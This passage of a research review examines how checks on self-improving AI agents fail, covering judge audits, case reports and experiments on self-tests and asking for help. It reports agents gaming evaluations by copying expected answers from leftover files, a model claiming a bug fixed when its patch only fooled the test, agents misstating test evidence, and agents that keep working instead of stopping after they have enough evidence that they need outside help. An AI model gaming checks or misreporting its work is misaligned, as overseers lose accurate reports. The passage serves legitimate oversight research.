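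The outside reference can be wrong too. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that they had kept out of the ensemble. The two models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts. With a single reference, random noise is also indistinguishable from an error that all the evaluators share. A second reference can distinguish them if its errors are independent of the first's, which is more plausible for a program check and a judge than for two similar language models.

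### How many trusted labels, and when

One use for trusted labels is to train a better proxy, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the gain over the starting model grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labeled comparisons behind the proxy and K is the allowed drift, measured as KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. The allowed drift should also grow only with the logarithm of M, because any further drift risks overoptimization. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely, though a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in place of people.

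Auditing takes far fewer labels than a strict guarantee. An agent needs about 180 trusted labels for each version to detect a fall from 70% to 60% good work at two standard errors. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on how much an ensemble can overrate the answer it selects, but with 80 labeled pairs the safety margin was about 0.61, compared with an estimated error variance of 0.017. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

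The labels also have to come at the right time. In Wang and colleagues' six runs, a single audit at step 200 would have come after exploits began in three runs and before they began in the other three. Once exploits took hold, their frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the runs. An agent with a fixed budget can spread its labels over many small audits and add up the evidence with a running total like CUSUM. It will then catch large drops in quality early and small ones eventually. It also makes sense to audit more often when the score suddenly starts rising faster or after the underlying model changes.

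A random sample can waste most of the budget. Jarmak gives an example where 1,000 items include 20 defective ones, so a random sample of 100 contains about two. If the judge misses one of them, its measured detection rate drops by 50 percentage points. With 40 defective items in the sample, one miss lowers the rate by only 2.5 points, though overall rates then need reweighting to match the real mix. An agent doesn't know in advance which items are defective, but it can oversample work that scores unusually high or looks unlike earlier work.

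### Why an audit on old cases stays reassuring

Repeating the audit with the same judge and the same items gives the same result, apart from noise, whatever the agent is now producing. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the bonus was there from the first step, but the number of outputs that earned it changed.

The effect on discrimination can be large. Suppose a judge passes everything with a certain feature and has a Youden's J of 0.8 on all other work. If the feature is equally common in good and bad work, and 2% of the old cases have it, J on those cases is 0.78. Once 60% of the agent's new work has it, J on that work is 0.32, but the old audit would still show 0.78.

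Afrin and Shihab warn that accuracy on a fixed benchmark can't replace checks on the optimized model's own outputs. The changes an agent has just adopted need trusted labels more than the rest of its recent work, because selecting for high scores favors work that the judge overrates.

The old cases are still worth keeping, because auditing the judge on both old cases and recent work helps locate the fault. If the judge does well on the old cases and badly on the recent ones, the work has moved beyond what it can assess. If it also does worse on the old cases than it used to, the judge itself has changed, perhaps because its provider updated the model or someone edited its prompt.

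## Case reports of running systems whose checks stopped working

Researchers who plant a flaw in an experiment know what it is and when it began. In a working system, people often find a broken check late, and the only account comes from whoever was running the system. Medicine calls this kind of evidence a case report. Nissen and Wynn (2014), in *The clinical case report*, conclude that such reports are good at revealing new problems and suggesting explanations, but can't establish causes or rates, because they describe cases without data on the population they came from.

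Accounts of failed checks in self-improving systems show that a failure happens and how it looked to the operators, but not how common it is. People have little reason to write about loops whose checks work, and they can't report failures they don't notice.

### Eleven days at a perfect score

gptme is an open-source tool for running AI agents. Bob, an agent that the developer Erik Bjäreholt built with it, ran a loop in March 2026 to improve gptme's own code. In each round, a greedy gate scored one proposed change on a suite of practical tasks called practical5. On March 19, Bob (2026), in *Autoresearch Finds Codeblock Parser Bugs Through Eval*, reported a perfect score as a success. The last two accepted changes had fixed real bugs in the code that reads a model's commands.

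*When Your Benchmark Scores 100%* (Bob, 2026) describes a loop that kept running while its benchmark failed to distinguish most candidates from the incumbent. In 31 of 35 attempts, the loop rejected a candidate that scored 1.000 because the incumbent had also scored 1.000. The other four varied slightly, and the loop reverted those too. The health checks measured only whether the loop was running, and its status lines showed an active service, two experiments and 20 of the day's 30 iterations used.

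In *When Self-Improvement Saturates*, Bob (2026) reports noticing on March 29, while reading the service logs, that the day's 20 iterations had produced no accepted change. A state file already recorded 35 attempts since the last improvement, but no alarm used that number.

Just before the stall, Bob had built a plateau detector, but it checked whether the agent kept choosing the same models and kinds of task. Bob's *Why Agents Plateau* (2026) describes a check for flat quality scores as still only planned. On March 24, during the stall, Bob's *Autoresearch Goes Mainstream* (2026) blamed plateaus in such loops on greedy search, which can't make creative leaps. This loop's score couldn't rise because it was already perfect, though greedy search may explain plateaus in loops with room to improve.

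The posts disagree on details. One says practical5 had 16 tests, while another describes nine tasks graded by a language model. At the stated 15 iterations a day, eleven days would give 165 attempts, not 35. An AI agent wrote all the posts, and gptme has a cloud service, which gives its developers an interest in showing that the tool can improve itself. The account of the central failure is still credible, because it reflects badly on the system and the quoted log lines show the failure directly.

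### What a high rejection rate can mean

The detector Bob wrote afterwards checks the last ten attempts. It reports saturation if all ten scored 1.0 and the loop accepted none. Otherwise, it reports possible saturation if the loop rejected more than 90%, which for ten attempts means all ten. At 15 attempts a day, it would have flagged the problem on the first day.

The rejection rate alone could not have revealed the problem, because productive loops also reject most proposals. In gptme's first overnight run, the loop rejected seven of ten changes while the score rose from 0 to 0.333. Two of the three accepted changes were not real improvements. Bob (2026), in *The First Overnight Autoresearch Run*, traced them to a file the agent had written to the wrong folder, where it could not affect the test. Bob also cites a loop by Yogesh Kumar that rejected 29 of 42 changes to an image model while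 more than halving its main error measure.

If a loop accepts 30% of its proposals at random, it will reject ten in a row after about 115 attempts on average. At an acceptance rate of 10%, that takes only about 19 attempts. Ten rejections in a row can also mean that the agent has run out of ideas or that the gate requires more evidence than the suite can provide.

The ceiling check has gaps too. If a single candidate breaks a test, its lower score disables the check for the next ten attempts. The second alarm would still go off, but it would not identify the cause. A suite with one faulty test might also never reach 1.0. Formal stopping rules and the saturation index use more of the data, but counting the tests the incumbent failed would have been enough here, because it failed none.

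Bob switched the loop to a harder suite and kept practical5 to catch new faults. Three days later, *When 100% Means Nothing* (Bob, 2026) reported the same problem with another suite, practical15. This time the loop detected the perfect score and exited early, so each of the five daily runs ended in under two minutes and wrote nothing to the history. The early exit saved computing time, but nobody received a message, so the loop sat idle. A detector that reads attempts would have had nothing new to read, but an alarm for missing records would have covered this case.

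Bob checked the replacement suite by running a small model on its three tests. The model passed one and timed out on the other two. Bob took this as a sign that the difficulty was right, but a short time limit or a faulty test can also cause timeouts. The result shows that the suite has room for higher scores, but it doesn't show that better versions of gptme would get them.

### A judge that ignored half its instructions

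Wang and Qi found a judge that always gave the same score, which a ceiling check would miss because the score was far below the maximum. They work at Uniphore, which sells a platform that it advertises as fine-tuning models autonomously. Before training a model, the platform collects records of agents' work, and the judge scores the collection's diversity from 0 to 1. If the score is too low, the platform does not train on the collection.

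The judge's instructions were to reward a wide range of source tasks and to penalize imbalance, where a few tasks supply most of the examples. The input included the imbalance as a number, which Wang and Qi varied while holding the rest of the input fixed. The table gives the average of ten runs for each setting.

| Source tasks | Prompt | Most balanced | Largest task 50% | Largest task 67% | Least balanced |
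|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Production | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | Imbalance removed | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | Numerical limit | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 6 | Production | 0.938 | 0.506 | 0.445 | 0.371 |
| 6 | Imbalance removed | 0.842 | 0.803 | 0.891 | 0.832 |
| 6 | Numerical limit | 0.919 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.094 |

With three source tasks, the production judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs. With six, it responded to imbalance as intended. For a second agent, the judge worked with three source tasks but returned a constant score with four, five and eight. Testing the judge in only one setting could therefore have missed the failure.

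Wang and Qi call this "silent gate collapse". In 9 of the 37 configurations they tested, the score was the same at every level of imbalance, and no error appeared. All nine used the production judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, but so did 24 of the other 28. There is stronger evidence against that judge: on identical inputs, two larger Claude models did respond to imbalance. The 9 of 37 figure comes from one gate in settings its developers chose, so it can't be used to estimate how often judges in general fail this way.

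Wang and Qi's "delete the signal" test finds such failures without trusted labels. The tester copies a real input and removes every trace of the property the judge is supposed to assess. Setting the property to a neutral value is not enough, because the judge could still react to the mention of it. The tester then runs the judge on both versions the same number of times and compares the scores. Wang and Qi needed 40 calls, and they recommend repeating the test after any change to the model, the prompt or the request format.

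They also checked whether the settings in their requests took effect, and three did not. The company's own gateway, for example, silently dropped the instruction to return a fixed output format.

Changing the prompt to state a checkable rule fixed the judge. The new prompt said "if the largest seed exceeds 50%, score at most 0.10", where a seed is a source task. The judge applied the cap in all 16 settings where the largest seed exceeded 50%. On matched inputs, it scored 0.10 or less in 30 of 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the original wording. Since the input already contains the largest seed's percentage, a line of code could enforce the same rule without a judge.

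### When a change may run without a person

Wang and Qi's measure of a verifier's strength is its Matthews correlation with a trusted reference. This is the ordinary correlation between two sets of pass-or-fail verdicts, and it runs from −1 to 1. If a share s of the work is good and the verifier passes a share q, the correlation follows from Youden's J:

strength = J · √( s(1 − s) / (q(1 − q)) )

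A judge graded 80 attempts at airline customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The reference for whether an attempt was good was mainly a program's check of the final database. The judge passed 30 of 38 good attempts and 4 of 42 bad ones, which gave a J of 0.69 and a strength of 0.70. The two measures are close because about half of the attempts were good. If only 5% had been good, the same error rates would have given a strength of about 0.45, so a minimum strength set on one mix of good and bad work may not suit another.

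The estimate is also less certain than one would expect from 80 attempts, because all 12 errors came from three tasks that the agent had attempted several times. The 95% interval for the strength runs from 0.36 to 1.00.

Under the platform's rule, a person must approve a change if the verifier's strength is unmeasured or below a minimum, or if the old version is gone. Prompt, tool and skill edits can therefore run unattended. Changes to a model's weights need approval even though the old weights remain available, because their verifier is the same kind of judge that collapsed.

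Under the rule, a strong verifier can't make up for a missing saved copy. Without a saved copy, the agent has to write a new change that undoes the old one, and that change must pass the same gate that wrongly let the old one through. In an experiment, restoring a saved prompt gave the same outcome as before on 95% of test tasks, the same rate as repeated runs of an unchanged agent. Three attempts to write an undo from scratch matched the original on only 75% to 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for repeated runs on those tasks.

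Even a perfect rollback can't reverse the effects a change had while it was live. Three accepted prompt edits changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. Nearly equal numbers of tasks switched from failure to success and from success to failure, so the average score barely moved.

### How much does a weaker verifier cost?

The rule needs a minimum strength, which Wang and Qi tried to find by corrupting a perfect verifier. For each of eight versions of the airline agent's instructions, they took the reference verdicts from two runs of each of 30 training tasks and flipped each verdict with a fixed probability. They then picked the version with the best corrupted score and measured it on 20 other tasks, averaging over 400 random sets of flips.

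| Verdicts flipped | Verifier strength | Loss in pass rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 0.80 | −0.1 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 6.7 |

The loss grows as the verifier gets weaker, but the trend is not statistically significant. The fitted line falls 6.5 points between a perfect verifier and a useless one, with a 95% interval from a fall of 23.4 points to a rise of 12.0. Wang and Qi estimate that confirming the trend would take about 220 test tasks, eleven times as many as they had. A second set of tasks, from retail, showed no trend.

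The best choice was only 6.9 points better than the average candidate, so even choosing at random could not do much worse. Random flips are also milder than the real judge's errors, because they partly cancel over 60 verdicts per candidate, while the real judge's errors repeated on the same tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't establish a safe minimum for judge strength, and it may understate the harm from a real judge of the same strength.

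Wang and Qi's employer, Uniphore, has a commercial interest in a rule that lets its platform make most changes unattended. Their evidence for measuring verifiers exposes a fault in Uniphore's own product, so it is more persuasive than their evidence for the rule as a whole. Prompt edits were the only changes they tested from start to finish, and they used a benchmark rather than live customers.

### Six rounds of calibrating a judge

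Another system rewrote the prompts of agents that reviewed contracts, checked compliance and assessed code. A judge scored the results, and over months of use the developers recorded eleven ways the evaluation failed. The code judge was often too generous. It rated one service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the service never released memory and would crash under sustained load. A human expert rated it 1.

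The developers tried to correct the judge in six rounds, each time comparing its scores with reference scores for 54 code repositories.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Written verification steps | 44.4% | 0.65 |
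| 5 | Score limits for another kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of better instructions brought no clear progress. In the last round, the developers changed only the order of the output, not the criteria, so that the judge had to write its reasons before its score. According to the developers, a model that gives its score first will then write reasons to justify that score.

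The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Exact agreement rose only from 25 of the 54 repositories in the first round to 28 in the last, and the developers ran each round once. People graded 15 of the repositories, and a model calibrated on those grades supplied the other 39 reference scores, so the table mostly measures agreement with another model. The final judge also matched 80% of the reference scores on the 15 repositories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set.

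### Checks that a judge can't overrule

An earlier failure resembled the collapse on Uniphore's platform. While rewriting the judge's prompt, the optimizer replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and the program that parsed it silently filled in a 3 for every score. The constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the old judge's inflated scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate adopted the broken prompt. If verifier strength had been measured as a correlation, it would have dropped to zero. A person found the fault during an audit.

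Unlike gptme's perfect scores, these came from copying. Some agents could read files left over from earlier evaluations, and they copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without file access. The developers noticed because the expected answer to one case wrongly reported an ordinary period as a serious violation. The agents gave that answer, which no honest analysis would produce.

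The developers then put fixed program checks around the judge. Agents can't access old results while they are being evaluated. Before the system tries a new prompt, a program limits the number of edits and examples, scans for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the output format is unchanged. A language model reviews what remains, but it can't approve anything the program has rejected. The system then runs the evaluation again and reverts changes that lower the score. Larger suites also have a fixed set of cases that the optimizer never sees, and the developers plant impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

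About 50 iterations produced 13 rejections and reversions. Six of these were changes that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the measured score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total overstates what the automatic checks caught, because it includes the placeholder prompt that a person had found. Two other rejections may have occurred because the optimizer's instructions allowed three new examples per change while the program allowed only one.

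A count of rejections also doesn't show how often a gate rejects harmless changes. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, measured this for a business-analysis agent that their team runs. They randomly split its users into two halves 4,000 times, so any difference the gate reported was a false alarm. A test that treated every turn of a conversation as independent gave at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. After they grouped the turns by user and recalibrated the thresholds, the rate fell to 4.5%. They then planted defects in the logs of one half. The new gate caught a rise of 3.2 percentage points in failed answers 80% of the time, but the rate of repeated requests had to rise by 18.1 points for the gate to catch it as often.

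## Experiments on whether agents notice that their own checks miss failures

In most of those case reports, a person found the broken check. An agent could in principle find such faults itself, because it can read and run the code and often wrote the tests. Four studies from late 2026 test how well agents notice that their work has failed when their own checks report no problem. This is a more basic ability than noticing that a score has saturated in an improvement loop. None of the studies involves that situation.

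### Programs that run without their author

In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied agents that write a program, improve it over several rounds and then leave it to run alone. The program chooses every action without calling a language model. In some versions of the experiment, the agent also writes runtime checks, which test at each step whether an assumption behind the program still holds and raise an alarm if it repeatedly fails. During development, task score was the only basis for choosing between programs, so agents got no reward for writing checks that would catch a failure.

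The experiments used five settings: the arcade games Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, and Kangaroo; the survival game Craftax; a simulated online service whose capacity needs change from hour to hour; and AppWorld, a set of simulated apps whose data the program compiles into a daily report.

Cao and colleagues then froze each program and changed its environment, for example by making the divers swim away. Separate agent sessions, which had seen neither the programs nor their results, wrote most of the changes. An independent evaluator scored each program over ten episodes and counted a failure if the program kept less than half of its original score. A failure counted as missed if the checks raised an alarm in fewer than five of the ten episodes. To measure repair separately from detection, the researchers called the agent back after failures whether or not there had been an alarm,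 and did not tell it what had changed.

The table compares the checks of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with two simple detectors. The outcome rule raises an alarm when the program's success count, such as the number of rescues, falls below half its normal average. The general monitor records the usual range of many statistics over 20 normal episodes and raises an alarm when any statistic leaves its range. "Needless" is the share of changed environments in which the program still worked but the detector raised an alarm.

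| Setting | Own checks: missed / needless | Outcome rule: missed / needless | General monitor: missed / needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 52% / 23% | 7% / 11% | 5% / 69% |
| Kangaroo | 55% / 8% | 9% / 0% | 18% / 58% |
| Online service | 64% / 13% | 8% / 0% | 0% / 52% |
| AppWorld | 89% / 0% | not available | 61% / 40% |
| Craftax | 0% / 32% | 25% / 7% | 0% / 100% |

Codex's checks missed more than half of the failures in four of the five settings. Craftax was the exception, but it produced only eight failures. The outcome rule missed few failures, as expected, because it closely follows the definition of a failure. Surprisingly, the agents did not write this obvious check themselves. AppWorld is harder because the program receives no information about whether its report is correct.

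The general monitor caught nearly every Seaquest failure but was poor at telling harmful changes from harmless ones. Its Youden's J (100% minus both error rates) was 0.26, about the same as for Codex's checks (0.25) and far below the outcome rule (0.82). In the two arcade games and the online service, the monitor rarely raised an alarm when nothing had changed, so it is better at detecting change than failure.

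The miss rates are uncertain. Five changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures, and the 95% interval for the 52% miss rate runs from 32% to 71%. When Cao and colleagues pooled the standard programs of all the models they tested, only the AppWorld interval lay entirely above 50%.

### Repair without an alarm

Codex could repair most of the failures that had raised no alarm. It fixed 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include programs that had no checks but exclude changes under which no program ever completed the task. One such change could have added 40 unrepaired Seaquest failures. Repaired Seaquest programs achieved 81% of their original score, up from 5% before repair. Two weaker open models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, rarely repaired the online service, so a better alarm would have helped them little.

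To estimate how much a missed alarm reduces success, Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day runs in which the environment changed before day 4. They measured the program's total success as a share of what it would have achieved without the change. For failing Seaquest programs, this share was 35% if nobody called the agent, 46% if the program's own checks triggered the call, 81% if the general monitor did, and 86% if the call came on the day of the change. Replacing the agent with a perfect repairer but keeping the program's own checks added only one percentage point.

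The replay allowed one repair session per run, so a false alarm before the change used it up. When early false alarms did not use up the session, the program's own checks reached 60%. Needless sessions also take time, but in the online service the general monitor did better than the program's own checks until one session used up the equivalent of 3.7 days of the program's work.

### Checks that never reach a verdict

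One Seaquest program checked that touching a diver increased the number of divers on board. After the divers began to swim away, the submarine never touched one, so the check had nothing to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero, and the program raised no alarm in any of the ten episodes. The assumption it checked was correct, but it had no check that pursuing a diver led to reaching one.

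The number of times a check succeeds can reveal this kind of failure. Cao and colleagues recorded how often each Seaquest check failed in normal play and raised an alarm when the count left its usual range. This missed 61% of the failures. When they also raised an alarm for an unusual number of successes, the rule missed 15% and raised alarms on about 4% of unchanged episodes. They chose these settings on the same data, but the rule also missed 11% to 20% of failures in other groups of Codex programs. It missed 48% for programs from six other models.

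A different threshold cannot make up for missing information. If P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of what a detector sees in healthy and failing runs, then

J ≤ TV(P₁, P₀)

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. If a detector receives only failed checks, and no check fails in either kind of run, the distance is zero and so is J. A detector that also receives how often the checks succeed may be able to distinguish the two kinds of run.

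### Telling the agent what its checks are for

The standard Seaquest instructions asked for checks but did not say that the program would later run alone or that an alarm would call the agent back. For a new set of programs, Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that only the checks could call the agent back. They also asked for checks that pass in normal use and fail when the program can no longer do its task, "whatever the reason".

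| Setting and model | Failures missed, standard instructions | Failures missed, with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, Codex | 69% | 6% |
| AppWorld, Codex | 95% | 0% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 94% | 84% |
| AppWorld, Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 51% | 87% |
| AppWorld, gemma-4-31B | 86% | 100% |

Cao and colleagues predicted that Codex would still miss at least 30% of the Seaquest failures and half of the AppWorld ones. Instead, all 16 new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, which none of the standard programs did. Without these progress checks, the new programs would have missed 70% of the failures. In AppWorld, Codex compared different ways of getting the same information, such as asking an app for a filtered list and filtering the full list itself.

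The better checks increased false alarms in unchanged Seaquest episodes from 6% to 10%. They also made the AppWorld programs almost three times as long and reduced the share of correct reports on normal days from 100% to 96%.

A lack of skill was evidently not the main problem for Codex, which could also recognize failures afterwards. Given unlabeled records, it said that the environment had changed in all 120 failing Seaquest episodes and in none of the 80 unchanged ones. The three open models recognized a change on only 62%, 50% and 10% of failing AppWorld days, so a lack of skill seems to be part of their problem. Mistral's apparent decline in the table is misleading, because half of its standard programs raised an alarm every day.

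Being told the purpose of the checks may not fully explain Codex's improvement, though. The standard AppWorld instructions already said that the program would run alone, that nobody would check its report and that a failed check would raise an alarm. With those instructions, Codex still missed 95% of the failures. The new paragraph also stated what the checks should respond to, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of explaining why the checks mattered. When the researchers instead told Codex to monitor every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged episodes.

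An agent running an improvement loop could use a similar progress check, such as an alarm that goes off if the gate accepts nothing for a set number of rounds. The gptme loop had no such check.

### Passing self-tests

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents notice mistakes in their own earlier work. They gave ten agents 73 tasks from real software projects. In each task, the agent builds a feature and then extends it in one or more stages, all in one session. Hidden tests score every stage, but the agent never sees the results and continues from whatever code it has written. The agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time but had a fully working feature at the end only 28.5% of the time.

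In 94.9% of stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Three language models labeled the stages from the agents' records, and a researcher who had not seen the labels agreed on 56 of 60 sampled stages. When agents noticed an error, they repaired it in 34 of 50 cases.

The agents' own tests gave little warning of failures. Of the stages that ended with passing self-tests, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of new behavior, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The figures imply that about 77% of the working stages and 70% of the faulty ones ended with passing self-tests, which gives a J of about 0.07. Among stages that followed a failed stage and ended with passing self-tests, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests.

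Wang and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the agent's tests addressed every stated criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. Secret requirements do not seem to explain these failures, because the specifications stated or implied the missing behavior in 46 cases, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code. The agents had written tests for the right requirements but had often misread them or left out a case.

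Failing self-tests did not help much either. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present. It ran the same test on the earlier code to confirm this in only 23 stages. Some dismissals were probably right, since 45.2% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found a similar pattern in longer sequences of smaller requests. Ten models worked through 280 chains of 20 requests, with a new conversation for each request. On average, they completed 51% of the chains. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. In a separate sample of 300 failed submissions, at least 43 came after the agent's own output had shown a failure in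 a test that also failed in the hidden check.

Many errors were outside the request that the agent was testing. In 44% of the chains that went wrong, the first failure was in something that had worked before, usually behavior from an earlier request. In one case, GPT-5.6 had added three ways to register a command in a software library. When next asked to make them work together, it saw that they were new and concluded there was no earlier behavior to preserve. Its tests passed, but two of them no longer worked when used separately. Keeping the tests from earlier rounds can help catch such errors, which an agent can miss if it tests only its latest change.

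Missed errors also made later work harder. Cuadron and Gupta compared how three models handled the same next request when starting from the agent's faulty code and from the developers' correct code. The agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often with the faulty code. But when both versions had passed the tests, the agent's code was almost as good a starting point as the developers'.

### What a passing test establishes

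A test can also pass for the wrong reason. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) describes an example from Django, a web framework. The reported bug was that a "flush" command, which should send waiting text to its destination at once, did nothing. The test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had ever happened.

A small Qwen model changed the write command so that every write caused a flush, but left the flush command broken. The test passed, and the model reported that it had fixed the bug. When Gao cleared the record after the first write and then called flush, the patch failed. The patch also introduced an error for outputs that accept text but have no flush command.

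The original test also failed before and passed after a correct repair by another model. No rule that uses only those results can tell the two patches apart, so the agent needs a test that isolates the behavior in question.

Agents can also ignore that a test never ran. In another Django task, a model broke code that the test program needed in order to start. Both requested tests returned "unknown", but the model claimed to have fixed the bug. In three other attempts that broke the same code, the agent made no such claim. A check that returns no verdict should count as missing evidence, as with the Seaquest check that never had a diver to test.

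Even when agents draw the right conclusion from a test, they can misreport the evidence. Gao gave two models complete or missing records of 16 tests and asked them to state the facts and give a verdict without claiming more than the evidence supported. Of the 128 responses, 122 gave a verdict, and all of those verdicts were correct. But 16 responses misstated facts and another 11 claimed more than the evidence allowed. Only 95 met all the requirements. A person who reads an agent's report therefore needs the original test output as well as the verdict.

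Gao chose tasks in which production code affected its own testing. The repair attempts used two small open models on 31 tasks. The results show how passing tests can mislead an agent, but not how often this happens.

### Reviews and a one-line correction

Having a second agent review the work did not solve the problem in Cuadron and Gupta's experiments. Each of the ten models reviewed 1,090 faulty submissions, each paired with a correct solution to the same request by the same model. Reviewers could write and run tests. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 77.0% of the faulty work and rejected 7.8% of the correct work, for a J of 0.15. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40.4% of the faulty work but also rejected 58.4% of the correct work, so its J was 0.01.

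These were difficult cases because the original agent had already submitted all the faulty work as complete. Some of the hidden tests may also have been wrong. When a language model re-examined suspicious cases from the benchmark, it attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to errors in the hidden tests. If the same share of the reviewed failures were acceptable work, the best reviewer's J would rise only to about 0.18.

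A message saying only that verification had failed was more useful. It led five models to repair 29% to 45% of their missed failures in one attempt. Cuadron and Gupta summarize this as "a third to a half", although their introduction says a tenth to a third. Starting a fresh conversation without the message did not help. With one such message after each failed request, chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, but the repairs sometimes broke other features.

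Wrong messages did little harm unless they were frequent. When Cuadron and Gupta falsely told two models that correct work had failed, about 98% of the resulting repair attempts left it working. False messages about one in ten correct submissions lowered chain completion by at most two percentage points, but false messages about half of them removed most of the benefit.

### Comparing the experiments

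The table gives J values for the checks in these experiments. For the runtime checks, J measures how well alarms separate failures from harmless changes.

| Check | Youden's J |
|---|---|
| Codex's runtime checks, standard instructions (Cao and colleagues) | 0.20 in Seaquest, 0.05 in AppWorld |
| The same, with the added paragraph | 0.82 in Seaquest, 0.91 in AppWorld |
| Final self-tests on feature stages (Wang and colleagues) | 0.07 |
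| Final self-tests on smaller requests (Cuadron and Gupta) | about 0.02 |
| Reviews by ten models (Cuadron and Gupta) | −0.02 to 0.15 |

Testing may have been useful despite the low values for self-tests. An agent normally fixes the errors its tests reveal before it submits, so the errors that remain are mostly ones those tests can't detect. The same happens in an improvement loop that keeps only changes that pass. A final pass therefore gives little information about the remaining errors, even if the tests caught many others along the way.

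Cao and colleagues and Cuadron and Gupta both found that agents could repair some failures they had not noticed, once the researchers prompted them to return to the task. The repair rates differ partly because the agents had different information. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, Codex could run its program in the changed environment and look for the cause, and in Seaquest a detailed report worked no better than a one-bit alert. Cuadron and Gupta's agents could not run the hidden tests, and naming the failed tests once helped them about as much as three rounds of telling them only that the work had failed. A simple alert may therefore be enough when an agent can reproduce the failure, but otherwise the agent also needs to know which test failed.

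## Experiments on teaching agents to stop and ask for help

In the repair experiments, the researchers called the agents back or told them that their work had failed. An agent running on its own has to decide when to stop and ask for help, and its training may have given it little reason to do so.

### When asking pays

Suppose correct work earns 1 point, wrong work costs c points, and stopping to ask costs h. If the agent's chance of being right is p, finishing the work earns p − (1 − p)c on average, and asking earns −h. Asking is therefore better when

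p < (c − h) / (1 + c)

With c = 3 and h = 0.2, the agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 70%. With c = 1, the threshold drops to 40%. If wrong work carries no penalty (c = 0), the threshold is below zero and the agent should never ask. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of assistants that can interrupt their users, organizes the research around a similar rule, that an assistant should interrupt only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected downside.

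Training that rewards only passing tests sets c to zero. A failed attempt and an honest report that the task can't be done both earn nothing, so the agent might as well guess. Such training also makes the decision to ask depend on the chance of passing instead of the chance of being right. With the judge from the earlier example, which passes 90% of good work and 80% of bad work, an agent with only a 20% chance of being right has an 82% chance of passing, so it would not ask even if there were a 3-point penalty for failing. A verifier that discriminates poorly but passes most work thus weakens the incentive to report the problem.

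The formula assumes that asking ends the task without a reward. If the answer lets the agent finish correctly, asking earns 1 − h, and the threshold becomes 1 − h/(1 + c). With h = 0.2, the threshold is 80% even when c is zero. Rewards for passing tests could therefore teach an agent to ask, if someone in the training environment answers.

### Blocked tasks with a known stopping point

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured how long coding agents continue once they have enough evidence that they need help. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 solvable bug repairs from ten Python projects and plants one of twelve faults in the agent's working environment. Six of the faults, such as a read-only source folder, block the repair until someone outside removes them. Three prevent only testing, so the agent can still save a repair and report it as unverified. Two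 disappear after one or two failed calls. With the twelfth, the reported bug is already gone.

For every fault except the two temporary ones, a written rule defines when the agent has enough evidence to stop. If a package is missing, for example, an import error isn't enough, because the agent might be able to install the package. An attempt to install or download it must also have failed. A program applies these rules to the log of each run to distinguish agents that give up too early from those that continue too long.

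Chen and colleagues collected 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each from eight models. In the runs that needed outside help but offered no special tool for requesting it, agents collected sufficient evidence 98.6% of the time, usually within the first ten steps. They still used up their budget in 33.5% of these runs, and on average made 38.9 further calls after the evidence was complete. They could have stopped honestly, because the submit command let them mark their work as unverified.

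Chen and colleagues call this the "evidence-action gap" and attribute it to training that rewards completed tasks. The incentive argument supports that explanation, but they did not vary the models' training, so the experiment can't confirm it. Four of the eight models account for nearly all of the 33.5%. Of the others, the two GPT-5.6 models never ran out of steps, and the two Qwen3-Coder models did so in less than 1% of runs.

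### An escalation tool

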